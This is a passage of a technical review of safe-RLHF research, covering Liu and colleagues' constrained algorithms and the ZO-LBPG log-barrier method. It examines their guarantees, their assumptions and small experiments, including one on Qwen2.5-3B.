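Liu and colleagues analyse two algorithms. The first asks evaluators about every possible action in every possible state, which is feasible in a small artificial problem but not in language. Both its average shortfall in helpfulness and its average violation of the limit are at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+L\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}}+\frac{\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}.$$

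Here $T$ is the number of training rounds, $M$ the number of evaluators who answer each question, and $H$ the number of steps after which the algorithm cuts off a conversation. The constant $L$ measures how much a small error in the evaluators' percentages can change the estimated harmlessness.

The second algorithm shifts the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction. People then compare conversations from the original and shifted policies, and their answers show whether the shift was an improvement. This takes fewer questions per round, but the first term of the bound becomes $d/T^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of states times the number of actions. Halving that term takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times for the first algorithm.

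The proofs assume that the curve linking harmlessness to labels is known, and that some policy exceeds the limit by a definite margin. The bounds are also very loose. With the logistic curve and a discount factor of 0.9, $L$ is about 22,000, so the middle term is above 3,000 even with 256 evaluators per question, although total helpfulness cannot exceed 10.

Neither algorithm was tried on a language model. The only experiment used an artificial problem with 10 states and four actions, and a program answered the questions exactly as the theory assumes. The first algorithm did nearly as well with 64 evaluators per question as with 256. The second was slower and needed more evaluators.

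The guarantee covers the average over all training rounds, so an overcautious policy in one round can offset a harmful one in another.

### Keeping every training policy within the limit

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* requires every policy that runs during training to meet every harmlessness limit, including the slightly shifted policies used only to collect comparisons. The paper calls this requirement SafeX-RLHF and argues that it matters because people may inspect or even deploy policies from the middle of training. The case for such a requirement is weaker for language models than for robots, since harmful text that only evaluators read does limited damage.

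The algorithm, ZO-LBPG, replaces the multiplier with a logarithmic barrier. If $m_i$ is the margin by which the policy exceeds harmlessness limit $i$, the algorithm maximises

$$\text{helpfulness}+\eta\sum_i \ln m_i ,$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive constant. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero. With $\eta=0.1$, the push back towards safety has a strength of 0.2 when the margin is 0.5 and 2 when the margin is 0.05.

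The algorithm estimates each margin from safety labels. Because these labels are noisy, it uses a cautious lower bound on the margin, which makes the push stronger, and keeps each update small enough that no margin shrinks by more than half. To reduce noise in the comparisons, the original and shifted policies use the same random numbers, so their responses are identical until the policies first choose differently.

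The safety proof needs a starting policy that already meets every limit with room to spare, such as a carefully fine-tuned chat model. It also assumes that the policy changes smoothly with its parameters, that the labelling curve is known, and that near any limit some change of parameters would improve all the margins that are nearly used up. Under these assumptions, every policy stays within the limits with high probability. Coming within about $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted helpfulness requires further assumptions, and takes on the order of

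$$\varepsilon^{-6}+d^{3}\varepsilon^{-5}\ \text{trajectories}\quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon^{-8}+d^{5}\varepsilon^{-7}\ \text{human answers},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $d$ is the number of trainable parameters. The paper emphasises that the first term in each sum doesn't depend on $d$. But even with eight parameters, the first term in the number of answers is the larger one only when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/32,768. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the second term is about 330 billion.

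The researchers compared ZO-LBPG with Liu and colleagues' second algorithm in the two experiments mentioned earlier. In one, they used an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three limits, and ran it with less and more noise in the answers. In the other, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on prompts from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), a successor to the Safe RLHF data.

| Experiment | Policies over a limit: primal-dual | Policies over a limit: ZO-LBPG | Smallest margin: primal-dual | Smallest margin: ZO-LBPG |
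|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, less noise | 66.6% | 0% | −0.118 | 0.052 |
| Artificial, more noise | 68.9% | 0% | −0.179 | 0.048 |
| Language model | 43.5% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.025 |

ZO-LBPG raised the language model's helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74, while the primal-dual method reached 2.94. The primal-dual policies that met the limit still averaged 2.86. A developer who only needs the final model to be safe could therefore train with the primal-dual method and keep one of the policies that met the limit.

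Staying within the limit doesn't make each reply harmless. In the artificial problem, total harmlessness could be at most 6.67, and each limit required at least 3. A conversation with a completely harmful first reply and completely harmless later ones would score 5.67.

The language-model experiment was also much simpler than the theory. The researchers trained only eight parameters and went back to treating each exchange as a single step, so they didn't test safety over a conversation. They simulated 256 evaluators for every question. Each run used about 157 million answers, which would take one person more than 21 years at 14 answers a minute without a break. The simulated answers came from Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. The same cost model also measured the safety margin, so any harmful response it scored as safe would have counted as safe throughout the experiment.
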